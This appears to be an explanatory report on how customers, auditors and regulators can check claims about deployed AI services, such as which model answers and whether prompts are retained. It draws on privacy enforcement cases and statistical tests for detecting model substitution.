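# How outsiders can verify claims about the use of deployed AI systems

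## What is claimed about deployed AI, and what checking a claim requires

People rarely run the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use on their own computers. The model, a very large file of numbers called weights, runs in a data centre, and the user exchanges text with it over the internet. Almost everything else the user believes about the exchange rests on the company's statements, for example that the answer came from the advertised model, that nobody kept the question and that no employee read it. Regulators depend on the same statements, as do businesses that build products on these models. Verifying such a claim means checking it from outside the company. The verifier may be a customer, a researcher, an auditor, a regulator or a foreign state.

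The literature goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely, and they recommended ten measures, including outside audits and secure chips. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with its own pilot verification system, dates the whole field from that paper in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Brundage and colleagues also complained that developers' claims are often too vague to assess, which is still true. One claim on their list, a promise to act in line with society's interests, gives a verifier nothing specific to check, whereas an outsider could catch a company breaking a promise to follow a stated data protocol.

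### One request and the companies that handle it

Suppose a customer of an online furniture shop asks the shop's chat assistant about returning a sofa, and gives an order number and a home address. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product, service or decision. Its software adds a "system prompt", instructions to the model that the customer never sees. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from such instructions, points out that every organisation in the supply chain can add its own, and that deployers and users often don't know about instructions others have added.

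The shop may not deal with the model's maker at all. It may use a reseller, also called a router or relay, which offers many models through a single account. One reseller, OpenRouter, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers, according to Rašić (2026) in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*. A provider here is a company that runs a model and answers requests to it, whether or not it trained the model. Encryption protects the customer's message on its way to the reseller and again on its way to the provider. But the reseller ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so it can read the whole exchange, including any passwords in it, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. The reseller can also rewrite the answer, and the shop's software cannot tell whether the answer it receives is exactly what the provider sent.

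A cloud host often owns the machines that run a provider's model, and who sees what data depends on the contract, even for the same model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's Claude models through a service named Bedrock. AWS handles the prompts there itself, and its *Data retention* page states that Anthropic does not receive them. Microsoft states that on its cloud, Anthropic operates the inference, meaning it runs the trained model to produce answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* adds that, for models on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic keeps some content there, including whatever its safety systems flag for its own review.

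| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The question and the answer | The hidden instructions, the model, the companies behind the shop |
| Shop (deployer) | The question, its own instructions, the answer, the bill | What the reseller forwards, what anyone further along keeps |
| Reseller | The whole exchange in readable form | What happens on the provider's machines |
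| Provider | The request as it arrives, and which model runs | What the reseller changed, what the shop does with the answer |
| Cloud host | Which machines are busy; the text too, unless something shields it | The purpose of the work, unless the text reveals it |

One company often fills several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. On Bedrock, AWS is both the provider and the cloud host.

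### Five kinds of claim

The simplest claim is about **which model answers**. A customer who buys access to, for example, the version of Meta's Llama model with 405 billion weights assumes that this version replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain why it might not. A provider can save a lot of money by running the version with 70 billion weights instead, or by "quantizing" the larger one, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits. A provider under heavy load might also reroute requests to a related model without meaning any harm. Each of these counts as model substitution if the customer does not know about it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models without publicly documenting where the requests go.

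Other claims concern **what happens to user data**. OpenAI states that since March 2023 it has not trained its models on data that customers send through its API, the interface that lets software make requests, unless the customer opts in. It may still store prompts and responses in logs to monitor for abuse. A separate, stronger promise, called zero data retention, is that the provider keeps no copy once it has served the request. When a customer uses a reseller such as OpenRouter, several promises may apply, because each provider behind it has its own policy on logging and training. These promises do not always hold. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, planted traceable data in two million prompts and reported cases where zero-retention settings had no effect.

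Some claims are about **how much is automated**. A lender may promise that a person reviews every refusal, or a start-up may sell as AI what its staff do by hand. The cloud provider AWS says in an undated help page, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, that abuse detection on Bedrock is automated and involves no human access to customers' inputs. Yet its documentation on retention lists three models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* page also described a setting that let AWS share such data with model makers, which AWS now says it does not do. A verifier therefore has to establish which product and date a claim covers before checking it.

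A fourth group of claims covers **who uses the system and for what**. OpenRouter samples a small number of prompts, has a model sort them into categories, and uses the results in its reporting and model rankings. Readers of those rankings cannot redo the sampling, because the prompts are private. Outsiders face the same problem when checking a provider's statement that no customer uses its model for surveillance, for example.

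The last kind of claim is about **how much computing power is in use, and for what**. Amodo gives the example of a claim that a set of chips does only inference and no training. Ordinary customers have little reason to care about this, but governments may. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers states that agree to deploy powerful models widely only after testing them for risks to international security. None of those states will want to limit its own deployment based only on a rival's word that it is doing the same.

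### Positive claims, negative claims and completeness

"This answer came from model X" is a positive claim about a single event. A verifier might be able to check it by rerunning the computation, without knowing anything about the rest of the provider's business. The negative claim "We never trained on your data" is much broader. It covers every training run, every stored copy of the data and every contractor with access, and it could later become false. To confirm it, a verifier would have to see all of these and also know that there were no others.

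Refuting a negative claim, by contrast, takes only one counterexample. Outside tests can therefore show that a company misuses data, but not that it doesn't. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state this limit explicitly in *What the Middleman Delivers*, which tested 20 relays. A relay can store every conversation and still return correct answers, so they could not determine whether it did by comparing answers.

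Positive claims turn into negative ones as soon as they become general. "All our answers come from model X" means that none comes from anything else. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model in a fraction *f* of requests, and a verifier checks *n* requests at random with a test that never errs. The chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the provider cheats on 1% of requests, 100 checks catch it with a probability of about 63%, and 300 checks with a probability of about 95%. If it cheats on 0.1% of requests, 300 checks catch it only about a quarter of the time. These figures overstate the verifier's chances, because real tests make errors and a provider may recognise when it is being tested.

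What the verifier lacks in these cases is completeness, the property that the evidence covers everything that happened, and not only what the claimant chose to show. Take a clinic whose assistant answered 1,000 patient questions on Monday, and which has promised to use model X only. It hands an auditor 990 records. Every one is genuine and every one shows model X. The other ten questions went to a cheaper model, and no amount of scrutiny of the 990 records will bring them to light. A count from somebody the clinic does not control might. If the messaging company that carried the questions counted 1,000, ten are missing. (If some patients asked by telephone, that count is incomplete as well.)

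The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues gives states two separate tasks. They would verify that the declared uses of large-scale computing power follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for all the work done in known data centres and checking that nobody has hidden others. This is hard, but a chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, as Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020, so states can check the reported work against a total. There is no such total for user data, because a company can copy a year of prompts to a disk without changing the original.

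### Tools that the methods share

A **hash** function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives an entirely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a string. Two people with copies of a huge model can therefore check that the copies match by reading 64 characters over the phone.

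A **digital signature** ties a message to whoever holds a secret key. The holder computes the signature with that key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If even one character of the message has changed, the check fails. A valid signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. For example, a provider can sign the words "model X wrote this" under the output of model Y. Hardware attestation tries to address this problem by having the processor, rather than the company, sign a hash of the code it has loaded.

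A **commitment** binds a company to some data now, which it can reveal later or never. For example, the company might publish a hash of its model's weights mixed with a secret random number. If it later discloses both the weights and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the weights are the original ones. The random number matters when the data are easy to guess, because anyone could identify a plain hash of "yes" or "no" by hashing both words. Establishing that the company runs the model it committed to takes further evidence.

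A **transparency log** is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them unnoticed. In the form that Xie and colleagues describe, the operator signs a short summary of everything in the log so far. One kind of proof shows that a given entry is in the log, and another shows that entries were only added between an older summary and a newer one. Neither proof shows that the log is complete, because an event that nobody entered leaves no trace in it.

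Language models read and write text in **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and customers usually pay by the token. The provider's token count is itself a claim. For identical requests, Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service, and they could not tell from outside whether the relays had added hidden text or changed the count. At each step the model assigns a **token probability** to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.04. The software then typically draws one token at random in those proportions, so the same model can answer the same question differently, and a changed answer does not prove that the model has changed. The probabilities can also show a difference between models that give the same answer, since two models may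 both write "Canberra", one at 0.93 and the other at 0.81. The provider decides whether customers see these numbers, which are usually given as logarithms. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

### What to ask of any method

Every verification method shifts trust from one party to another without eliminating it. Xie and colleagues designed a router whose operator cannot read the traffic, because a sealed part of the processor handles it. Customers no longer have to trust the operator, but they do have to trust the processor's manufacturer. The design also assumes that the provider behind the router is honest, and it does not address physical attacks on the chip. Wu and colleagues compared relays with the official services, a comparison that works only if the official services themselves deliver what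 they advertise.

Who can use a method depends on the access it needs. Wu's team needed only ordinary paid accounts, which let them work independently and detect a difference in behaviour, but they could not identify the model behind it. Baker and colleagues' options include devices that intercept the data passing between chips, which no customer could install. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have deep access to non-public information because published information alone cannot justify trust. Stronger conclusions generally require more access, and the company under examination controls most of it.

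A method may also work only until the provider learns of it. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also mix answers from the genuine model and a substitute until the difference is too small to detect statistically, or return less information with each answer. After researchers found that they could reconstruct a model's full output scores through one feature of the interfaces, several large providers removed or restricted that feature. Whatever the providers' motive, an auditor who had relied on the feature would have lost the tool.

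Verification methods vary widely in how much overhead they add. The sealed router of Xie and colleagues adds about six milliseconds to a request. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation ran as stated without revealing anything else about its secret inputs, add substantial overhead for large language models, according to Cai and colleagues. Many of the devices that Baker and colleagues discuss do not exist yet or remain untested against a determined opponent, so their overhead is unknown.

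Checking a claim can also expose confidential information. Model weights are trade secrets, and a log detailed enough to show how people use a system contains much of what they wrote. Amodo favours "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders may check and withhold everything else. This helps protect trade secrets, but it helps less when keeping to one claim makes another hard to check. A provider that honours zero data retention, for example, keeps no record of what its customers asked, so it has very little evidence of what they used the model for.

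## Self-certification and hired assessors: the record in data protection

When a provider promises not to keep copies of prompts, most customers have only that promise to rely on. This is self-certification, in which a company publicly states that it meets a rule, for example in a privacy policy, and others accept the statement without inspecting anything. If a large customer or a regulator wants more, the company pays an assessor, often an accounting firm, to confirm the statement in a report. Nothing further happens unless someone finds evidence that the statement is false, in which case a regulator may investigate.

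Internet companies have been through this whole sequence many times, over promises that AI providers now make too, such as deleting data on request or using it for only one purpose. In the United States, the regulator is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against businesses that deceive consumers, even unintentionally. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that a company almost never pays anything for a first false statement about privacy if consumers lose no money directly. It accepts an order, and faces fines only if it then breaks the order. A company can also protect itself by promising very little. In Gray's reading, the privacy policies of Google and Facebook gave users so little privacy that the FTC would have struggled to call any use of their data a misuse.

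### Promises to delete

The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used a personality quiz to harvest the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, according to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's ruling on the case. The quiz app told users that it would not download their names or anything else that identified them, but the FTC alleged that it collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead straight to a named profile.

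Facebook learned of the harvesting in 2015. It demanded that Cambridge Analytica and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, certify in writing that they had destroyed the data. Both did, and Facebook accepted the certificates without inspecting the firm's computers. In March 2018 the New York Times and the Observer, working with a former employee of the firm, reported that copies still existed. The Times had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt that year, and the FTC's final order against it, in December 2019, imposed no fine.

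The firm made a second false claim that was much easier to check. Until at least November 2018, it said it took part in Privacy Shield, a scheme under which companies could move Europeans' data to the United States, although its certification had lapsed that May. The Department of Commerce keeps the list of participants, as the FTC noted when it closed the case, so anyone who looked there could have seen that the claim was false, whereas no such list exists for the copies of a dataset.

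A deletion promise can fail without any dishonesty. Until 2010, the cars that photograph roads for Google's Street View also recorded "payload data", the contents of what people sent over unsecured home Wi-Fi. Google signed an undertaking with Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and should have deleted the British data by December 2010. In July 2012 it told the ICO that it still had some, according to SCL's *Google’s Street View and the ICO* (2012). Inside Privacy's *Google Contacts ICO* reported that Google had found the data in an internal review, which also turned up data from ten other countries. A few months later Google found another disc of payload data.

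The ICO accepted that Google had kept the data by accident but criticised a "serious lack of management oversight", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Britain Orders Google To Delete Street View Data*. Google had every reason to get rid of the discs, but it apparently didn't know it had them. WiredGov's *Further action for Google over Wi-Fi data collection* (2013) reports that the ICO gave Google 35 days to delete the remaining data and told it to report any further discs, or face prosecution for contempt of court. The ICO imposed no fine and still relied on Google to look for the discs.

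Two later American cases involved machine learning. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged in 2021 that until at least October 2019 it had deleted none of them. It had also used some users' photos to develop facial recognition. Amazon told people they could delete the recordings made by its voice assistant, Alexa. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent objected, and that when parents did ask for deletion, it did not remove the written transcripts from all its databases. Amazon paid $25 million. Everalbum paid nothing, but it had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and every facial recognition model and algorithm it had developed with users' photos.

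The order to delete models takes away a benefit that a fine would leave in place. Without such an order, a company that trains a model on data it should have erased can erase the data later and keep the benefit, because what the model learned is in its weights. The FTC had put a similar clause in its order against Cambridge Analytica, covering any algorithms derived from the Facebook data. It does not always require companies to delete models. The Alexa order barred Amazon from building or improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete, but did not make it destroy models it had already trained. An order on the same day against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, did require the destruction of models derived from videos that staff had viewed unlawfully.

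Everalbum, which had already made a false promise of deletion, had to confirm the deletions in a sworn statement. The risk of a perjury charge raised the stakes for whoever signed it, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's word because they couldn't see whether a copy of a photo or model had survived.

### Facebook and its assessor

The more elaborate version of self-certification adds a hired assessor. Facebook's is the best documented example. In 2011 the FTC charged the company with deceiving users about who could see their data. Facebook settled, and the order, final in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy controls. The order also required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years and certify that it was working. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms.

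The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes what happened during those years. Users could restrict a post to their friends, but if a friend installed an app, its developer could also collect data on the user, including photos, birthday and political views. The main privacy settings page carried a warning about this when the order took effect, but Facebook removed it about four months later. In April 2014 the company announced that it would end the practice, but gave existing apps another year. Dozens of favoured developers kept their access after that year, some until June 2018.

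Facebook did not generally vet developers before giving them data. Developers ticked a box agreeing to its rules, and Facebook relied on enforcing those rules afterwards. According to the complaint, Facebook considered how much money a developer was worth to it when deciding how to punish violations. According to internal documents cited in Chopra (2019), *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Facebook stopped apps from collecting excessive data unless they spent more than a certain sum on advertising.

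PwC reported none of this and may not have noticed it. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" in the two years to February 2017, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. Facebook had known about Cambridge Analytica for more than half of that period.

One reason is that Facebook, the complaint alleges, never told its assessor about the uneven enforcement. But a good audit should be able to find what management leaves out, and Gray explains why this one was unlikely to. Google and Facebook had both chosen an attestation, a review in which management makes assertions about its own programme and the assessor looks for evidence to support them. A security expert whom Gray quotes compares this type of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Google made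 seven assertions, including that it had a written privacy programme and that specific employees worked on it. The assessor confirmed, for example, that a written privacy policy existed and that some staff had received training.

Gray borrows another example, password security, to show what a real test involves. An assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set a weak password and sees whether the system allows it. To test a zero-retention promise in the same way, an auditor would send a distinctive prompt and then search the provider's storage for it, instead of reading the provider's retention policy.

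Facebook also had a large say in what its assessor examined. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described a privacy programme with nine assertions, supported by 61 controls. The FTC had asked for PwC to verify in detail how its assessment covered the companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", on the understanding that Facebook would pass it on. PwC wrote that it read the order as covering only Facebook, so it had left out affiliates that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. That reading is defensible, but it meant that Facebook could put part of its business outside the assessment by how it organised an acquisition. When the FTC asked a similar question in 2017, Facebook wrote the explanation and PwC added a short letter calling it consistent with PwC's report.

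Chopra, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, observed that compliance monitors often lack independence from the firms that pay them. This is plausible but hard to prove in any given case, because a lenient assessor and a badly informed one write the same report. Google's first assessment, also by PwC, ran to 30 pages. The law professor Chris Hoofnagle, quoted in the Daily Herald, said it contained "not a whiff of noncompliance". Yet Google faced accusations in the same period of intercepting internet traffic and scanning emails.

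The FTC brought no charge under the 2012 order for six years despite numerous complaints, according to *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a timeline by EPIC, a privacy group that had made some of the complaints. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after the news reports about Cambridge Analytica. Facebook settled for $5 billion, about 33 days of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) described this as almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Chopra, argued that Facebook had probably gained more than $5 billion from its conduct, and that the majority had cited no analysis of those gains.

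The new order requires the assessor to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not to rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove it. The privacy programme now explicitly covers WhatsApp and Instagram. The first report under these rules, from a different firm, did find "gaps and weaknesses" and called for substantial additional work, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Facebook was still choosing and paying its assessor, which suggests that the method and the threat of removal matter at least as much as who pays. But this is one report on a six-month-old programme, and any new programme is bound to have gaps. The FTC, with input from the company and the assessor, also redacted much of the detail from the public version as confidential.

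### Phone numbers for security

The same complaint also covers a different type of claim, about what data is used for. Facebook encouraged users to add a phone number so that it could text them a login code, and did not adequately disclose that it would also use the number to target advertisements. Academic researchers demonstrated the practice in 2018. They added numbers to test accounts for login security only, then found that an advertiser who uploaded those numbers could reach the accounts. Outsiders can rarely see how a company uses data internally, but they could in this case because Facebook sold advertisers the ability to target users by phone number.

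Twitter did much the same. It had been under an FTC order since 2011, and outside assessors reviewed its security programme every two years. From 2013 to 2019 it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, and more than 140 million supplied them. It also let advertisers use this information to target ads. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019, describing it as inadvertent, and paid $150 million in 2022.

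### Selling the certificate

Some companies are paid to vouch for others. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that their privacy practices met certain standards, and it advertised that it recertified every site each year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

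TRUSTe (2014) replied in an announcement that the missed checks were less than 10% of the total and affected only clients with multi-year agreements. If that percentage and the reported number of missed checks are both right, TRUSTe carried out most of the more than 10,000 reviews due in those years. That is a fair defence, but TRUSTe had a financial reason to skip the ones it missed. Those clients had already committed to pay for the following years, so an annual review would have cost TRUSTe money and could only have lost it a customer.

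AI start-ups show their customers compliance documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant describes how well a company protects customer data. Delve sold software that used AI to help companies obtain these documents. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that an anonymous former client had accused Delve of generating fake reports and of using "US-based auditors" that were shells for foreign certification mills. Delve disputes this and says its reports are similar because they use standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, have said they are moving to competitors.

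These remain allegations, and the identical wording is weaker evidence than it may seem, because honest assessors also use a lot of boilerplate. Gray found that Facebook's assessor answered one of the order's questions largely by repeating the order's own text. Even if every accusation against Delve turned out to be wrong, a customer who receives a compliance report would still have no good way to tell from the report alone whether anyone examined the systems it describes.

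### Who found the false statements

| Company and claim | Check in place | Who found that it was false | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica: we destroyed the Facebook data | Written certificate | Journalists and a former employee | No fine; deletion of data and algorithms |
| Facebook: you control who gets your data | PwC assessments | The FTC, after news reports | $5 billion |
| Facebook: we need your number for security | PwC assessments | Academic researchers | Part of the same settlement |
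| Google: we will delete the Street View data | Signed undertaking to the ICO | Google, in an internal review | No UK fine |
| Twitter: we need your number for security | Outside assessments under an FTC order | Twitter | $150 million |
| Everalbum: we delete photos when you leave | None | The FTC, after press coverage of the app | No fine; deletion of photos and models |
| Amazon: you can delete Alexa recordings | None | Children's privacy groups, then the FTC | $25 million |
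| TRUSTe: we recertify every site each year | None | The FTC | $200,000 |

No hired assessor appears in the third column. The companies themselves made two of the eight discoveries, although Google made its discovery only after regulators had reopened the matter.

The table shows how checks fail but not how often, because enforcement files include only companies that were caught. They leave out companies that kept their promises, companies that broke them undetected, and companies that quietly fixed a problem after an assessor found it. The table therefore can't show that assessors never find anything or that most companies lie.

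### How often statements are false

Estimating how often statements are false requires testing a whole sample, chosen without knowing which ones are false. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label listing the data their app collects. To test these labels, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, installed 1,687 apps from the German App Store on phones where they had planted 18 recognisable pieces of data. They opened each app without interacting with it and recorded what it sent. At least 276 of the apps, or 16%, transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true figure is probably higher, since an app that nobody logs into or uses has little opportunity to send undeclared data.

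*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), a study of 1,759 iPhone apps, found higher rates. About a fifth of the apps claimed to collect no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one software library made for tracking, and 69% contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran. The 16% is a share of all the apps tested, while the 69% is a share only of apps that claimed to collect no data, so the two studies don't really conflict. Contacting a tracking company is also weaker evidence than transmitting a planted item, since Apple's definition of "collecting" leaves some room for argument.

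Paying for a certificate may not help. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman checked websites that held a TRUSTe seal against independent safety ratings and found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. He argues that a seal that is easy to get appeals most to the sites that need to reassure visitors.

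A large AI provider with a legal department may well have a lower error rate than the app developers, many of which are small companies that paste in other companies' code without knowing exactly what it sends. But Google also had a legal department, and it still lost track of its discs. Researchers can't settle the question by repeating the app studies on AI providers, because those studies relied on a phone's owner being able to record everything that leaves the phone. A person who sends a prompt to a provider cannot see what happens to it in the data centre.

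### The case for taking a company's word

Self-certification survives for good reasons, mainly cost. In 2011 an FTC official predicted that a proper privacy audit of a company like Google or Facebook could take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Al Gidari, a lawyer who had represented Google before the FTC, told Axios that regular formal audits of dozens of products and services are not possible (*Privacy smokescreen*, 2019). A written promise costs almost nothing and can cover every product from the day it launches. App stores also list far more apps than any regulator could inspect.

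A published statement also creates liability. Gidari's other argument was that internal processes work well because people lose their jobs, or go to jail, when those processes fail. Nobody went to jail in the cases above, and Chopra objected that the Facebook settlement gave its executives immunity. But the 2019 order requires Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to certify compliance personally every quarter. A false certificate could bring civil and criminal penalties, so he has a strong reason to ask questions before signing.

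Whether liability deters a company depends on its chances of getting caught. Suppose that breaking a promise earns it $100 million and it expects to be caught one time in ten. The penalty then has to exceed $1 billion before honesty pays better on average. Chopra notes that in another case, in 2012, the FTC obtained more than five times Google's unjust gains. A penalty of five times the gains deters only a company that expects to be caught more than one time in five. A scandal also loses the company customers and adds legal fees, so the real threshold is somewhat lower. A broken promise about an app is fairly easy to discover. It is surely much harder to discover that a provider has kept prompts on an internal server, so a fine that works for apps could be far too small for AI.

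Regulators can raise those odds by checking only some of the certificates they receive. California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, now has an Audits Division that will review companies' compliance attestations and the results of their cybersecurity audits. Privacy World's *CalPrivacy Update* (2026) expects the division to "look under the hood" and pass what it finds to the agency's enforcement staff. A company that signs a false attestation would then risk being caught by a random inspection as well as by a leak.

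Customers can also insist on specific wording. If a provider promises to delete every prompt within 30 days, including backups and transcripts, and then fails to do so, a court can recognise that as deception. The Alexa transcripts show why the promise should list the copies it covers, since a promise to delete only "recordings" leaves room to dispute whether it also covers everything made from them.

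## Testing from outside which model is answering

A customer who pays for a named model can check whether that model is answering without the provider's permission. Every answer contains some evidence about the model that wrote it, so the test needs only an ordinary account and some statistics.

Cai and colleagues state the problem formally. Given a prompt *x*, the advertised model produces each possible answer *y* with a certain probability, written P_spec(y|x). The service that the customer actually reaches produces it with probability P_actual(y|x). The verifier sees only samples of answers, and has to use them to decide between two hypotheses:

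H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all the prompts that customers send

H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some of them

If the provider sends a fraction *f* of requests to another model, with distribution P_alt, then

P_actual(y|x) = (1 − *f*) · P_spec(y|x) + *f* · P_alt(y|x).

When *f*, the fraction of answers that come from the substitute, is small, the two distributions are almost the same and substitution is much harder to detect. A test can err by accusing an honest provider (a false alarm) or by missing a real substitution. Its power is the probability that it catches a real substitution. Researchers usually allow a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a test with 5% power is useless because it accuses dishonest providers no more often than honest ones.

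### Asking its name and setting it an exam

The obvious test, asking the model what it is, is unreliable. When Cai and colleagues tried it, models typically gave their family name and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but correctly stated their size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A quantized copy gives the same name as the original. A provider can also change the name with one hidden instruction. When told that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, models from other companies generally identified themselves as LLaMA.

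Benchmarks, which are standard exams for models, do better against crude swaps. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general knowledge exam called MMLU, and the version with 8 billion scored 62.8%, so anyone could spot that substitution. But a quantized copy of the larger model scored 77.8%, and on a set of hard science questions it beat the original. (A customer might wonder how much harm there is in a difference that no exam can find. Possibly not much, but quantization can also affect a model's safety or biases, which these exams don't measure.)

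Tests of writing style also fail to distinguish a model from its quantized copy. In earlier research, software trained on samples of text could tell different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained similar software to tell four models from their quantized copies, it was right between 49% and 52% of the time, no better than chance.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

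If the model's weights are public, the verifier can run a copy and compare its answers with the service's. Model equality testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, measures the similarity *k* of two answers, for example by counting the positions where both have the same token. With *a* standing for the service's answers and *b* for the copy's, it computes

average *k*(a, a′) + average *k*(b, b′) − 2 × average *k*(a, b).

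The measured difference between the two sets is near zero if they have the same source. To find out how large a difference is suspicious, the verifier shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates the difference each time.

Cai and colleagues found that this test had less than 20% power on smaller models, even when every answer came from a quantized copy. Power was higher on larger models, but it fell to about 5% when 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy and the rest from the original.

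Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send an ordinary prompt to the service once and to their own copy of the claimed model many times. They then rank the service's answer among the copy's answers by how unusual its words are. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, ranks clustered at one end indicate a different model. In their experiments, this test detected substitutes more often than model equality testing did with the same number of requests.

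Token probabilities are better evidence than text when the provider discloses them. According to Cai and colleagues, they can reveal even quantization or a minor version change. But they also vary slightly with the chips and software, so a verifier cannot require an exact match. It cannot require identical text either. The team set several services and its own copies of two models to always pick the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, but the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts.

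### Swapping one request in ten

Suppose a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, and a tester submits 200 requests. The substitute will answer about 20 of them, and most of those answers will look unremarkable because two good models answer most questions in similar ways. Suppose the tester has a method that flags 20% of the substitute's answers as odd, but only 1% of the real model's. The tester should then see about six odd answers, four from the substitute and two from the real model, compared with about two from an honest provider.

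Another honest provider might apply a repetition penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from reusing words. If the penalty makes 3% of its answers look odd, this provider also produces six odd answers. The table shows how often the tester would accuse each provider under two thresholds.

| Provider | Odd answers expected in 200 | Accused if more than 5 are odd | Accused if more than 10 are odd |
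|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, usual settings | 2 | 2% | Almost never |
| Honest, repetition penalty | 6 | 56% | 4% |
| Swaps 10% of requests | 6 | 52% | 3% |

With the lower threshold, the tester accuses the honest provider with the penalty slightly more often than it accuses the cheat. The higher threshold protects the honest provider but misses the cheat 97% of the time. Because both providers produce odd answers at nearly the same rate, sending 2,000 requests wouldn't help, and the tester needs a better definition of "odd" instead.

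In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, proposed one. They start from the surprisal of each token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.04, their surprisals are 0.07 and 3.2. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model over an answer and records three numbers for each token *t*: its surprisal *s*ₜ, the average surprisal *H*ₜ that the model would expect at that point, and the variance *σ*ₜ². The score of the whole answer is

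*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²).

A typical answer scores near zero, and one above 3 contains text that the claimed model would rarely write.

API-TAIL next accounts for differences in settings between the tester and an honest provider. These tend to shift all of a provider's answers together, whereas a partial swap makes a few answers very strange and leaves the rest alone. The test recalculates the scores at 151 values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and keeps the value that brings their total closest to zero. It then counts the answers that score above 3. To set the threshold for that count, the tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 configurations an honest provider might plausibly use, including some with repetition penalties, and uses the one that produces the most false suspicion. The thresholds ranged from five to eight odd answers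 in 200.

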